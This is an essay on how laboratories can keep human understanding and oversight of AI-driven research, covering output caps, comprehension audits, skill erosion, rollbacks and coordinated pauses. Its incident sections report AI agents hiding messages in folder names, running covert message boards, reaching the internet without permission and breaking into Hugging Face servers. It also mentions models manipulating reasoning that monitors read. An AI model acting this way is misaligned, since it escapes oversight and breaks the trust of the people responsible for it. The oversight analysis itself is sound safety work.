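Submissions that score above a threshold or exceed the submitter's allowance have to take a slower route that takes up a person's own time. In Naito's illustration, the submitter shows identification at an office and waits there for two hours multiplied by the ratio of the score to the threshold, so a score eight times the threshold means a 16-hour wait. He rules out fees because wealthy submitters could pay them. He doesn't recommend the waiting room, since it would be hardest on disabled people and those who live far away. He uses it only to show that such a route is possible.

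In the median case of his simulation, the whole design delays when work outgrows review capacity from year five to year eight. Most of this advantage disappears if submitters learn to beat the score within about six years. The inputs are assumptions, so these figures mainly show which parts of the design matter. Limits on the number of submissions help most, because they slow the growth of the load, while hiring and scoring only change its level. The cap guarantees that reviewers aren't hurried, but not that the queue stays short. Even with the whole design, half the work exceeds capacity by year ten in the median case, compared with 82 per cent if the institution only hires and trains reviewers.

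An AI laboratory can run fewer agents, so it doesn't need a waiting room. The cap on hours would work well there. If reviewers have 100 hours a week and a typical item takes half an hour, agents may add 200 items a week to the shared code and results, and the rest stays separate until reviewers reach it. Managers can then see the queue and argue about it. The score would work less well, because agents could learn to split a large change into many small ones, and a long proof that a machine can check would count as heavier than a one-line change to a safety test. Naito excludes fields with a reliable mechanical check, and a laboratory could exempt such results too.

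### Two papers a month

Scientists have started to try simpler caps. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. A year earlier, its computer-science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already been peer reviewed. According to Naito, the section blamed a large rise in submissions mainly on AI-assisted writing. He considers private platforms and journals the most realistic places to try such limits because they can do so without new laws.

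A limit on how many items each person can submit doesn't limit the total, because more people can always join and co-authors can take turns submitting. The limit also fails if people can open extra accounts, so Naito would combine it with identity checks. A limit gives people a reason to put more into each submission, and he warns that the work of reviewing can keep growing while the number of submissions stays level.

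An institution could combine a limit on output with a test of understanding. For example, a conference might require a video of an author explaining each paper. This would be a weak test, because the author could read out an AI-written explanation and would face no follow-up questions. Live questions would be harder to prepare for. Pennock (2026) holds in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that scientists who use such agents must answer questions about the resulting work from other scientists and the public.

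A laboratory that limited each agent's output would have a worse version of arXiv's problem, because it could start another copy of an agent in seconds. The limit would have to apply to the whole laboratory or to each person who approves work.

### Less computing power, older models

Governments could instead limit the computing power used for the research. *How to pace the US frontier*, by Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, suggests that each leading US company use at least 70 per cent of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable.

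Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so this plan doesn't require them to. Auditors would instead check that the company publishes the code and results of all work done with the safety share, apart from agreed exceptions. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay the full cost of research that its competitors could use.

Limiting model improvement to a fixed share of a company's computing power restrains output only temporarily if the total keeps growing. Suppose a company now uses half its computing power to improve its models, and its agents' output is proportional to the computing power they use. Cutting that share to 5 per cent reduces output tenfold. But if the company's total doubles every seven months, as worldwide AI computing capacity has, output returns to its old level after 7 × log₂ 10, or about 23 months. An absolute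 limit would work for longer, until better software got more research out of the same chips. The 25 per cent for safety could also produce far more research than people can review, much of it on the fuzzy questions they judge worst.

Another of the group's proposals would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This gives people time to learn how a model behaves before it helps build the next one, though it doesn't reduce how much the agents write. It also delays any chance for a model to sabotage research or give its successor its own goals. AI Futures Project chose these rules to lower the risk of catastrophe, not to match research output to what people can review, so a laboratory could comply with either rule and still have nobody who understands its work.

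### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing that understanding directly through a comprehension audit, in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to an independent auditor. The audit covers a "contribution", a unit of work that changes the laboratory's products or beliefs, such as a new dataset or a finished experiment. A contribution may include hundreds of agent runs, and whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it.

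The auditors are technical experts who first learn the laboratory's systems, as a new employee would. They then follow its code changes, experiments and planned releases, and choose some contributions to audit at random and others because the work is important or the records suggest that nobody looked at it closely. They read the code, results and decision records before telling the contributors anything, and then call a meeting at short notice. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the contribution goes on hold.

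The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to ninety minutes. Contributors may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. They must also say if they learned something only after approving the work. The auditors ask follow-up questions, partly to find out whether contributors rehearsed their answers.

Between them, the contributors need to thoroughly understand the design (including the choice of datasets), how the software behaves, and why they made their main decisions. They need only a good familiarity with the findings and the analysis. They don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field can yet do that reliably. At least one contributor needs to be able to answer each question, but it doesn't have to be the same person every time.

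A contribution can pass, pass on condition that the team fixes a lesser gap by a deadline, or fail. A single critical gap fails it. The laboratory must then stop releasing anything that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has filled the gaps in its understanding. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its right to release work. Contributors can appeal to a review board, which relies mainly on the record of the original meeting so that appealing doesn't give them extra time to study. Any restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Managers must not punish individuals for a failure.

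For the mislabelled dataset, an auditor would ask where the labels came from and who had checked them, and might discover that nobody had. But a team that checked a sample and missed the errors could pass the audit. Bodkin and colleagues don't count errors of scientific judgement as failures of understanding, though the auditors should mention them in their recommendations. In one of their fictional examples, a team takes a shortcut to meet a deadline and passes because it knows exactly what it put off. The audit tests whether people can explain their work, so it complements planted errors, which test whether people catch mistakes.

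### How many audits are enough

If a share p of all contributions would fail, a randomly chosen one passes with probability 1 − p. All of n independent audits pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, (1 − p)ⁿ must be at most 0.01, so n must be at least ln 0.01 / ln (1 − p). This gives the earlier figures of 17 audits for a failure rate of 25 per cent and 90 for a rate of 5 per cent. If the failure rate were 5 per cent, a laboratory that did 17 audits a quarter would find a failure in only 58 per cent of quarters.

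A clean record proves less than these figures may suggest. After 17 passes in a row, the laboratory can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 16 per cent, and after 90, that it is below about 3.3 per cent. Only randomly chosen audits count towards these estimates, because the cases auditors pick as suspicious should fail more often.

No laboratory has piloted the method. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month trial with 22 audits, enough for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one failure if a tenth of contributions would fail. They estimate that the trial would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the auditors' introduction to the laboratory. That is about 45 auditor hours per audit, so 90 audits would take one person about two years.

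The trial has no binding consequences and would mainly show whether auditors agree with one another. If they found no gaps in the staff's understanding, the staff might understand their work well, or the audits might miss gaps. To check, a laboratory could include a few people who had no part in the work and had studied only an AI's summary of it, without telling the auditors who they were. If those people also passed, the audit would be too easy.

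### A minimum level of understanding

Audits need a standard, and Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer one for human oversight generally. They argue that below a minimum level of understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, a person can still approve work but can no longer govern it. Someone above the threshold can do three things:

- verify an output, which means finding unsupported steps and contradictions instead of asking whether it sounds right
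- reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure when something fails
- recognise when evidence is missing and the work should stop.

Strength in one ability doesn't make up for weakness in another. A researcher who spots a wrong label but can't work out which of the thirty experiments it affects is below the threshold, because she can't direct the repair.

Lin and colleagues would periodically test people without AI help, for example by asking engineers to diagnose a deliberately inserted bug. If people fall short, the institution should change how they work with the AI, narrow their role, or give the responsibility to someone who can handle it. Bodkin and colleagues build on this idea and add a procedure with binding consequences. Lin and colleagues test what a person can do now, whereas an audit tests what a team understood when it approved the work. Five specialists could pass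 an audit together even if none of them could reconstruct the whole contribution after an accident.

The claim that oversight collapses suddenly at a threshold rests on argument rather than measurement. Lin and colleagues reason that AI help hides the loss of understanding until something unusual happens. That would explain why people notice the loss suddenly, but the understanding could still have declined gradually. The paper also gives no number for the threshold, so each laboratory has to decide how much understanding is enough.

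### Whether reliance on AI erodes the skill to check it

Caps and audits help only if people could understand the work given enough time, and using AI may make them less able to. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 52 software engineers completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 17 per cent lower on the quiz and hadn't completed the tasks significantly faster. As The Next Web's *Never-skilling* points out, the gap was largest in debugging, which is close to what a reviewer of AI code has to do.

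The result depended on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write the code and then worked to understand that code averaged 86 per cent on the quiz and took 24 minutes over the tasks. Those who handed over everything averaged 39 per cent and took 19.5 minutes. Those who kept relying on the AI to debug averaged 24 per cent and took 31 minutes. Working to understand the code therefore seems to have taken about a quarter more time than complete delegation. But these averages come from only 26 people in six groups, and participants chose how to work, so the best group may have scored highest because it contained the keenest learners.

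The experiment measured whether people acquire a new skill, and there is less evidence about whether experts lose skills they already have. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Some worried that their skills were fading. The company describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose them by relying on it. A few did some tasks without AI to stay in practice. Others weren't concerned, and one accepted that their skills were fading but thought they could recover them if necessary.

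These are opinions from staff who answered under their own names, and better models have long since replaced the ones they used. Some of the skills they are losing may no longer matter, just as most programmers no longer need to manage a computer's memory by hand. The interviews also suggest that senior engineers have fewer chances to teach junior staff, who now take many of their questions to Claude. This effect is slower, and a quiz would not detect it.

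Fan (2026) concludes in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that existing data can't settle whether AI erodes skills across the population, because usage records show what people produce with AI, not what they could do alone. A laboratory that ran random audits every quarter would have better evidence about its own staff. If the failure rate rose while the questions stayed equally hard, staff understanding would be falling behind the work, either because people had lost skills or because the work had become harder.

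### Cramming, capture and competitors

The hours spent in audits are a small part of the burden, because people would also have to understand their work before approving it. A laboratory whose agents produce ten times what its staff can follow would have to slow down or keep failing audits. Bodkin and colleagues intend the audits to slow research. This would also slow useful work, including safety research, so it makes most sense to start with contributions that many others depend on.

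Staff could cram for an audit, since an AI can teach them enough in the two days before the meeting to understand the selected contributions. This does no harm in itself, but passing would no longer be evidence that they understand the contributions that weren't selected. Auditors can make cramming harder by giving short notice, asking unexpected questions, and requesting evidence from the time of approval. The ban on punishing individuals removes one reason to cheat, but managers will still want to avoid a failed audit because it delays the release.

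If staff can't cram for audits, random selection gives them a reason to understand everything they approve. When a laboratory audits 22 of its 1,000 contributions a quarter, each has only a 2.2 per cent chance of being examined. Someone who answers for ten contributions a quarter has about a 20 per cent chance of facing at least one audit that quarter, and a 59 per cent chance over a year. A pilot could test whether that is enough to change anyone's habits.

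Auditors may also become reluctant to fail a laboratory that pays them or gives them access, particularly when there are so few large laboratories to audit. Bodkin and colleagues suggest rotating auditors, having a separate board oversee them, and eventually passing a law that requires audits and stops laboratories from choosing their auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, though neither promise includes testing what staff understand. Auditors must be as expert as the people they examine, so a general loss of skill would eventually weaken them too.

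None of these measures binds a competitor who doesn't take part. AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at roughly four to eight months. It estimates that if American companies stopped, Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up, because they get much of their progress from American models and algorithms. That gives the United States some room to slow down alone temporarily, but not permanently. Audits slow a laboratory much less than stopping would, so they may be easier to sustain without an agreement. Covert projects could escape audits, but at the frontier they would need amounts of computing power that are hard to hide.

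A laboratory could also use the audits to set the cap. Suppose it does 22 random audits a quarter and lowers the cap whenever three or more contributions fail. If 5 per cent of all contributions would fail an audit, it would lower the cap unnecessarily in about 10 per cent of quarters. If 25 per cent would fail, it would lower the cap in 94 per cent of quarters. The laboratory should set this rule before any results come in, because managers are most likely to want an exception when a release is close and the audits have gone badly.

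## Pausing and rolling back an automated research programme

A laboratory that lowers its cap after failed audits slows new work but leaves its earlier results in place. If some of those results may be wrong, it can also stop an agent, which ends one run, or pause the programme, which halts all new work or some kinds of it and keeps existing work. It can also roll the programme back to an earlier state, which withdraws what agents built on the faulty work.

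In the case of the mislabelled dataset, stopping the agent that wrote the labels prevents more wrong labels, and pausing the programme prevents a thirty-first experiment. Only a rollback addresses the thirty existing experiments. A narrowly corrigible agent accepts all three orders, but people still have to find out which experiments used the labels.

### What a rollback needs

A rollback starts from a saved state, such as an old version of a dataset or a checkpoint, which is a copy of a model's weights from some point in its training. In 2025 OpenAI fully rolled back a GPT-4o update that had made the model sycophantic. Louie, in *TAI #151*, traces the fault to a small change in what training rewarded, made alongside several other updates. OpenAI still had the previous version, so it could return users to it.

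A rollback has to restore a state saved before the fault began, and people may not know when that was. In May and June 2026, agents in OpenAI's training runs learned to exchange messages and reach the internet through Artifactory, a service that was supposed to supply them only with software packages. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from OpenAI's early disclosures that the company had repaired the service in July and gone on training the same models. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discussed this in *Import AI 468* in August, though he acknowledged that he had no inside knowledge, and he works for a competitor. He wrote that a proper rollback would have required a checkpoint from before the model broke into Artifactory and no training data from after the break-in. If the later data were kept, a restored model could learn the same habits again from records of what the agents had done.

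A laboratory also needs a record of what depends on what. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in describes how the company removed the family of research models mainly responsible. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family and locked its weights away. On 25 July the company stopped training and running the main model and everything derived from it. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted that model. The next day it shut down another, little-used checkpoint from the same family that the earlier search had missed. The search missed this checkpoint even though OpenAI knew exactly which models it wanted to remove, and a laboratory usually knows less than that about a research error.

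The number of experiments that depend on a faulty result grows quickly. Suppose two new experiments build on each result a week after it appears, and none do so later. One faulty result then has 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 descendants after four weeks and 2,046 after ten. If each experiment builds on a single earlier one, and one link in ten is missing from the record, following the recorded links from the fault finds 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent, of the experiments four steps away and only 35 per cent of those ten steps away.

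Software can log every file an agent opens, so the record can be much better than any that human scientists keep. But it will still miss some of a faulty dataset's influence. An agent may read in a summary that a training method works and choose its next project accordingly, without opening the dataset behind that claim.

Finally, somebody has to withdraw the conclusions. The experiments may only need to be rerun with the right labels, which agents can do quickly if the computing power is available. The laboratory must also find the decisions people based on those experiments and decide which to reopen. The older the fault, the more sound work a rollback discards. Anthropic found one of its break-ins seven months after it happened. A laboratory that found a research error that late, and had no record of what depended on it, would have to choose between keeping the error and discarding seven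 months of work.

### What nobody can take back

A laboratory can withdraw a result from its own systems, but it cannot stop everyone who has read it from using it. Retraction, the formal procedure for withdrawing a published paper, works only partly. Jodi Schneider and colleagues examined 112 papers that cited a 2005 clinical trial report after a journal retracted it in 2008 for falsified data, and 107 of them did not mention the retraction. Other retractions may have worked better, but researchers went on citing this trial in support of a treatment for eleven years, even though anybody could have looked up the notice.

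Withdrawal can be stricter inside a laboratory, because software can block a withdrawn dataset from being loaded. Withdrawing work quickly also helps. OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts in October a day after releasing them, so others had little time to build on them.

Nobody can recall model weights once outsiders have downloaded them. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the old copies keep working. Clark describes a suggestion from the AI company Thinking Machines that developers release open-weight models in stages. A developer would first let people use the model on the developer's computers, then let them adapt it there, and finally release the weights. The developer can still end access during either of the first two stages, and may learn something from them before releasing the weights.

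Changed beliefs are harder to trace. A director who has read thirty reports in favour of a training method may still prefer it after she learns that the labels were wrong, and may not remember how much of her confidence came from those reports. Similarly, if a laboratory has trained a newer model on the reports, deleting them does not remove what the model learned.

Most steps fall somewhere between fully reversible and permanent. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* describes reversibility in general terms as the degree to which an effect would fade by itself or people could undo it if they tried. A laboratory could use this as a rough guide to where to pause. Running another experiment needs little thought, training the next model on the results needs more, and releasing the weights needs the most.

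### The value of waiting

The economic case for pausing before an irreversible step comes from *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which considered development that would permanently destroy a natural area whose value is not yet known. Suppose an owner can clear a forest for farming or preserve it. She knows how much the crops are worth, but not how much the forest is worth. If she clears it today, she can't undo the decision. If she waits a year, she may learn the forest's value, and can still clear it.

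OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines the value of waiting as the amount by which waiting improves the expected outcome, compared with the best choice a decision-maker could commit to today. The value comes from what she learns in the meantime, so it doesn't depend on her disliking risk. If she will know no more next year than she does now, she gains nothing by delay.

Suppose a laboratory is about to train its next model on its agents' results. A pause for review costs 10, in any unit, and there is a 5 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would cost 300 if the laboratory went ahead. On average, the fault costs 0.05 × 300 = 15, so a pause at 10 looks like a bargain. But the pause saves that money only if reviewers find the fault. If they find it with probability q, the pause pays when

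0.05 × q × 300 > 10

which means that q must be more than two thirds. Reviewers who would recognise 40 per cent of such faults save 6 on average, and the pause costs 10. The laboratory has lost 4 by being careful.

The laboratory might do better to return to a state that its staff already understand. Suppose this discards work worth 12 and removes the fault, whether or not anybody finds it. The laboratory then saves 15 and loses 12. If one fault in five is older than the saved state, rolling back doesn't remove it, and the average saving drops to 12, the same as the value of the discarded work. A pause therefore depends on people being able to understand the current work or having an earlier state that they did understand.

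The result is sensitive to the size of the loss, which is usually the number people know least about. If the fault would cause a loss of 3,000 instead of 300, the pause is worthwhile as long as reviewers find at least one fault in fifteen. Someone who thinks the next model could cause a catastrophe can reasonably want a pause even if the reviewers find few faults. The OECD chapter reports something similar from a study of forests in Costa Rica. Uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but it mattered considerably less than valuing the forest correctly.

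Waiting can also do permanent harm. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where delay avoids spending that people can't recover but lets warming continue. Pachocki (2026) argues in *An Alien Mind* that there is only a short time to use the best models to secure critical computer systems before hostile AI agents can break into most of them. If an AI laboratory's pause stopped that work, it could leave those systems open to attack as well as delay research.

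### What OpenAI paused in 2026

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in is probably the best-documented pause of AI research so far. It consisted of several restrictions with different triggers.

| When | Trigger | What OpenAI restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Discovery that agents had compromised its research infrastructure | The container service, which provides isolated computers for training. OpenAI shut it down, then restored it with tighter limits |
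| Two weeks after the break-in | The same incident | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment, while staff strengthened the research environments and extended monitoring |
| From 7 August | Preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities | Work with Astra, which could continue only in research environments with higher security |

The July measures followed actual harm, while the August one followed evidence of what Astra might be able to do. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff then decided case by case which work could resume, giving priority to safety and alignment research. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

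OpenAI also reported that, in the week after 7 August, the share of its chips' time that went to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent in the reinforcement learning work it analysed. The time given to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total time, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

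Astra-class work had already fallen sharply in July, and most of what remained until 6 August was meant to test the new security measures. Some of the later fall may reflect the end of those tests. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with researchers switching to other models, and that this fits what the researchers reported. The figures cover one week at one company.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* says that the computing moved rather than stopped. That was reasonable if the danger lay in Astra's hacking skills, because the restriction kept the most dangerous model in secure surroundings and let safer work continue. If the aim had been to let people catch up with their agents, it would have been a poor outcome, because reviewers would have returned to a pile of results that had grown almost as fast as before.

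A laboratory that pauses a project to give its reviewers time must also limit the total amount of research it runs, or use the freed computing power for work that adds little to the review backlog. Repeating earlier experiments would be a good choice, since it also helps to find faults.

An interruption earlier that July had gone much worse. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team had noticed agents using their own message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July the agents overloaded Artifactory, and it failed. The security team blocked one route the agents had used, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the messages. OpenAI then restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. The leaders who handled the failure didn't know how important the message board was. By 8 July agents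 had built another one by hiding messages in folder names, and on 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI had stopped the work and accidentally restored the service to a cleaner state. It had not changed the models that had learned to use the board, because the people in charge thought they were repairing a security hole. If they had seen the May observation, they might have kept the evaluations closed.

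### What should trigger a pause

A detected fault is the easiest trigger to defend. Suppose a spot check finds wrong labels in one dataset, and this raises the chance of a serious fault elsewhere from 5 to 50 per cent. The pause in the example is then worthwhile even if reviewers find only one fault in fifteen. The disadvantage is that someone must notice a fault first.

People may also notice a fault and argue about it while the work continues. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff linked an alert to the message board and advised that the run did not need to stop. Under a rule introduced after the break-in, the most severe alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which is where Thiokol's engineers had expected it to be on the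 night before the Challenger launch. The rule applies only to what the monitors flag, and OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used by the work it covers.

A missed milestone is a convenient time to pause, because the laboratory has already chosen the test and the people who will review the result. But missed milestones mostly reveal faults that make results worse. Wrong labels that make a useless method look good would help the programme meet its milestone. A laboratory could catch some of these faults by also pausing when a result is much better than anyone expected.

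People can fail to understand the work even when there is no sign of a fault. A failed comprehension audit, for example, puts a hold on releases that depend on the work. In the earlier example, a failed audit would be evidence that q is low, which was the reason not to pause. But a pause can still help, because q can change. If the people responsible spend the pause learning how the work was done, they may raise q above two thirds. If they can't, they can return to the last version they were able to explain. Waiting for two weeks would not by itself raise q or restore that version.

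Pachocki expects AI progress to be limited more and more by how far monitoring can be trusted. OpenAI checks its models mainly by monitoring their written reasoning, and he reports that this is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, are getting better at manipulating it, and can do more without writing anything down. A company that slowed down for this reason would be acting before an incident, when a pause can prevent the most harm but is hardest for managers to justify because nothing has visibly gone wrong.

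A pause also needs a condition for ending it, because a pause with only an end date expires whether or not anyone has learned anything. Anthropic writes that a credible pause between companies has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides, and the same seems true inside one laboratory. OpenAI says it has clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

### Calls for a shared slowdown

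Proposals for developers to pause together are older than these incidents. *Coordinated Pausing*, written after the release of GPT-4, suggested that all leading developers stop certain work when a safety test shows that a model has sufficiently dangerous abilities. In 2026 the companies began to ask for something similar. Anthropic wrote in June that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development. It expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

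On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). It had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warned that AI capabilities might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they didn't ask for a slowdown itself.

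Others wanted more. Earlier in July the AI Futures Project had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote that the companies should start pacing development together. Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards, which outside auditors or governments could enforce.

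The usual objection to pausing is that rivals would continue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a dilemma in which everybody may be safer if all slow down, but whoever slows down alone risks defeat. American companies and officials also fear losing the lead to China, where developers release the weights of increasingly capable models. Anthropic concedes that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change who leads.

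This objection is strong against a long pause and much weaker against a short one. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, restricted Astra in August and still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its pause also didn't force other developers to choose between pausing too and overtaking it. Anthropic had already disclosed three break-ins by its own models during tests, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that it saw no need for such a pause because its safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require one.

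Clark summarises *Racing to Ruin*, a paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia that examines the objection more closely. It models two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. Each is unsure whether the other is rational enough to stop. If trust is low, both keep going until the disaster happens. If trust is high, two rational firms will very probably stop. At intermediate levels of trust, either outcome is possible.

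At middling levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can break an agreement to stop that would have held without it. A firm that will learn quickly whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting to see, so each may prefer to stop second. Very fast detection restores the agreement, because neither firm can gain much by continuing in secret. The model assumes that both firms know how the danger grows as the technology improves. Real laboratories disagree about this, and a firm that thinks the danger is small has less reason to stop at any level of trust.

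Fast detection is also difficult. Anthropic points out that companies can hide training runs far more easily than governments can hide missile silos, and that the chips used for training have many other uses. Inspectors would have to watch a developer's total computing as well as its largest training runs. Otherwise, a developer could keep to the agreement and move its chips to other research, much as OpenAI's researchers appear to have done within a week of the limits on Astra.
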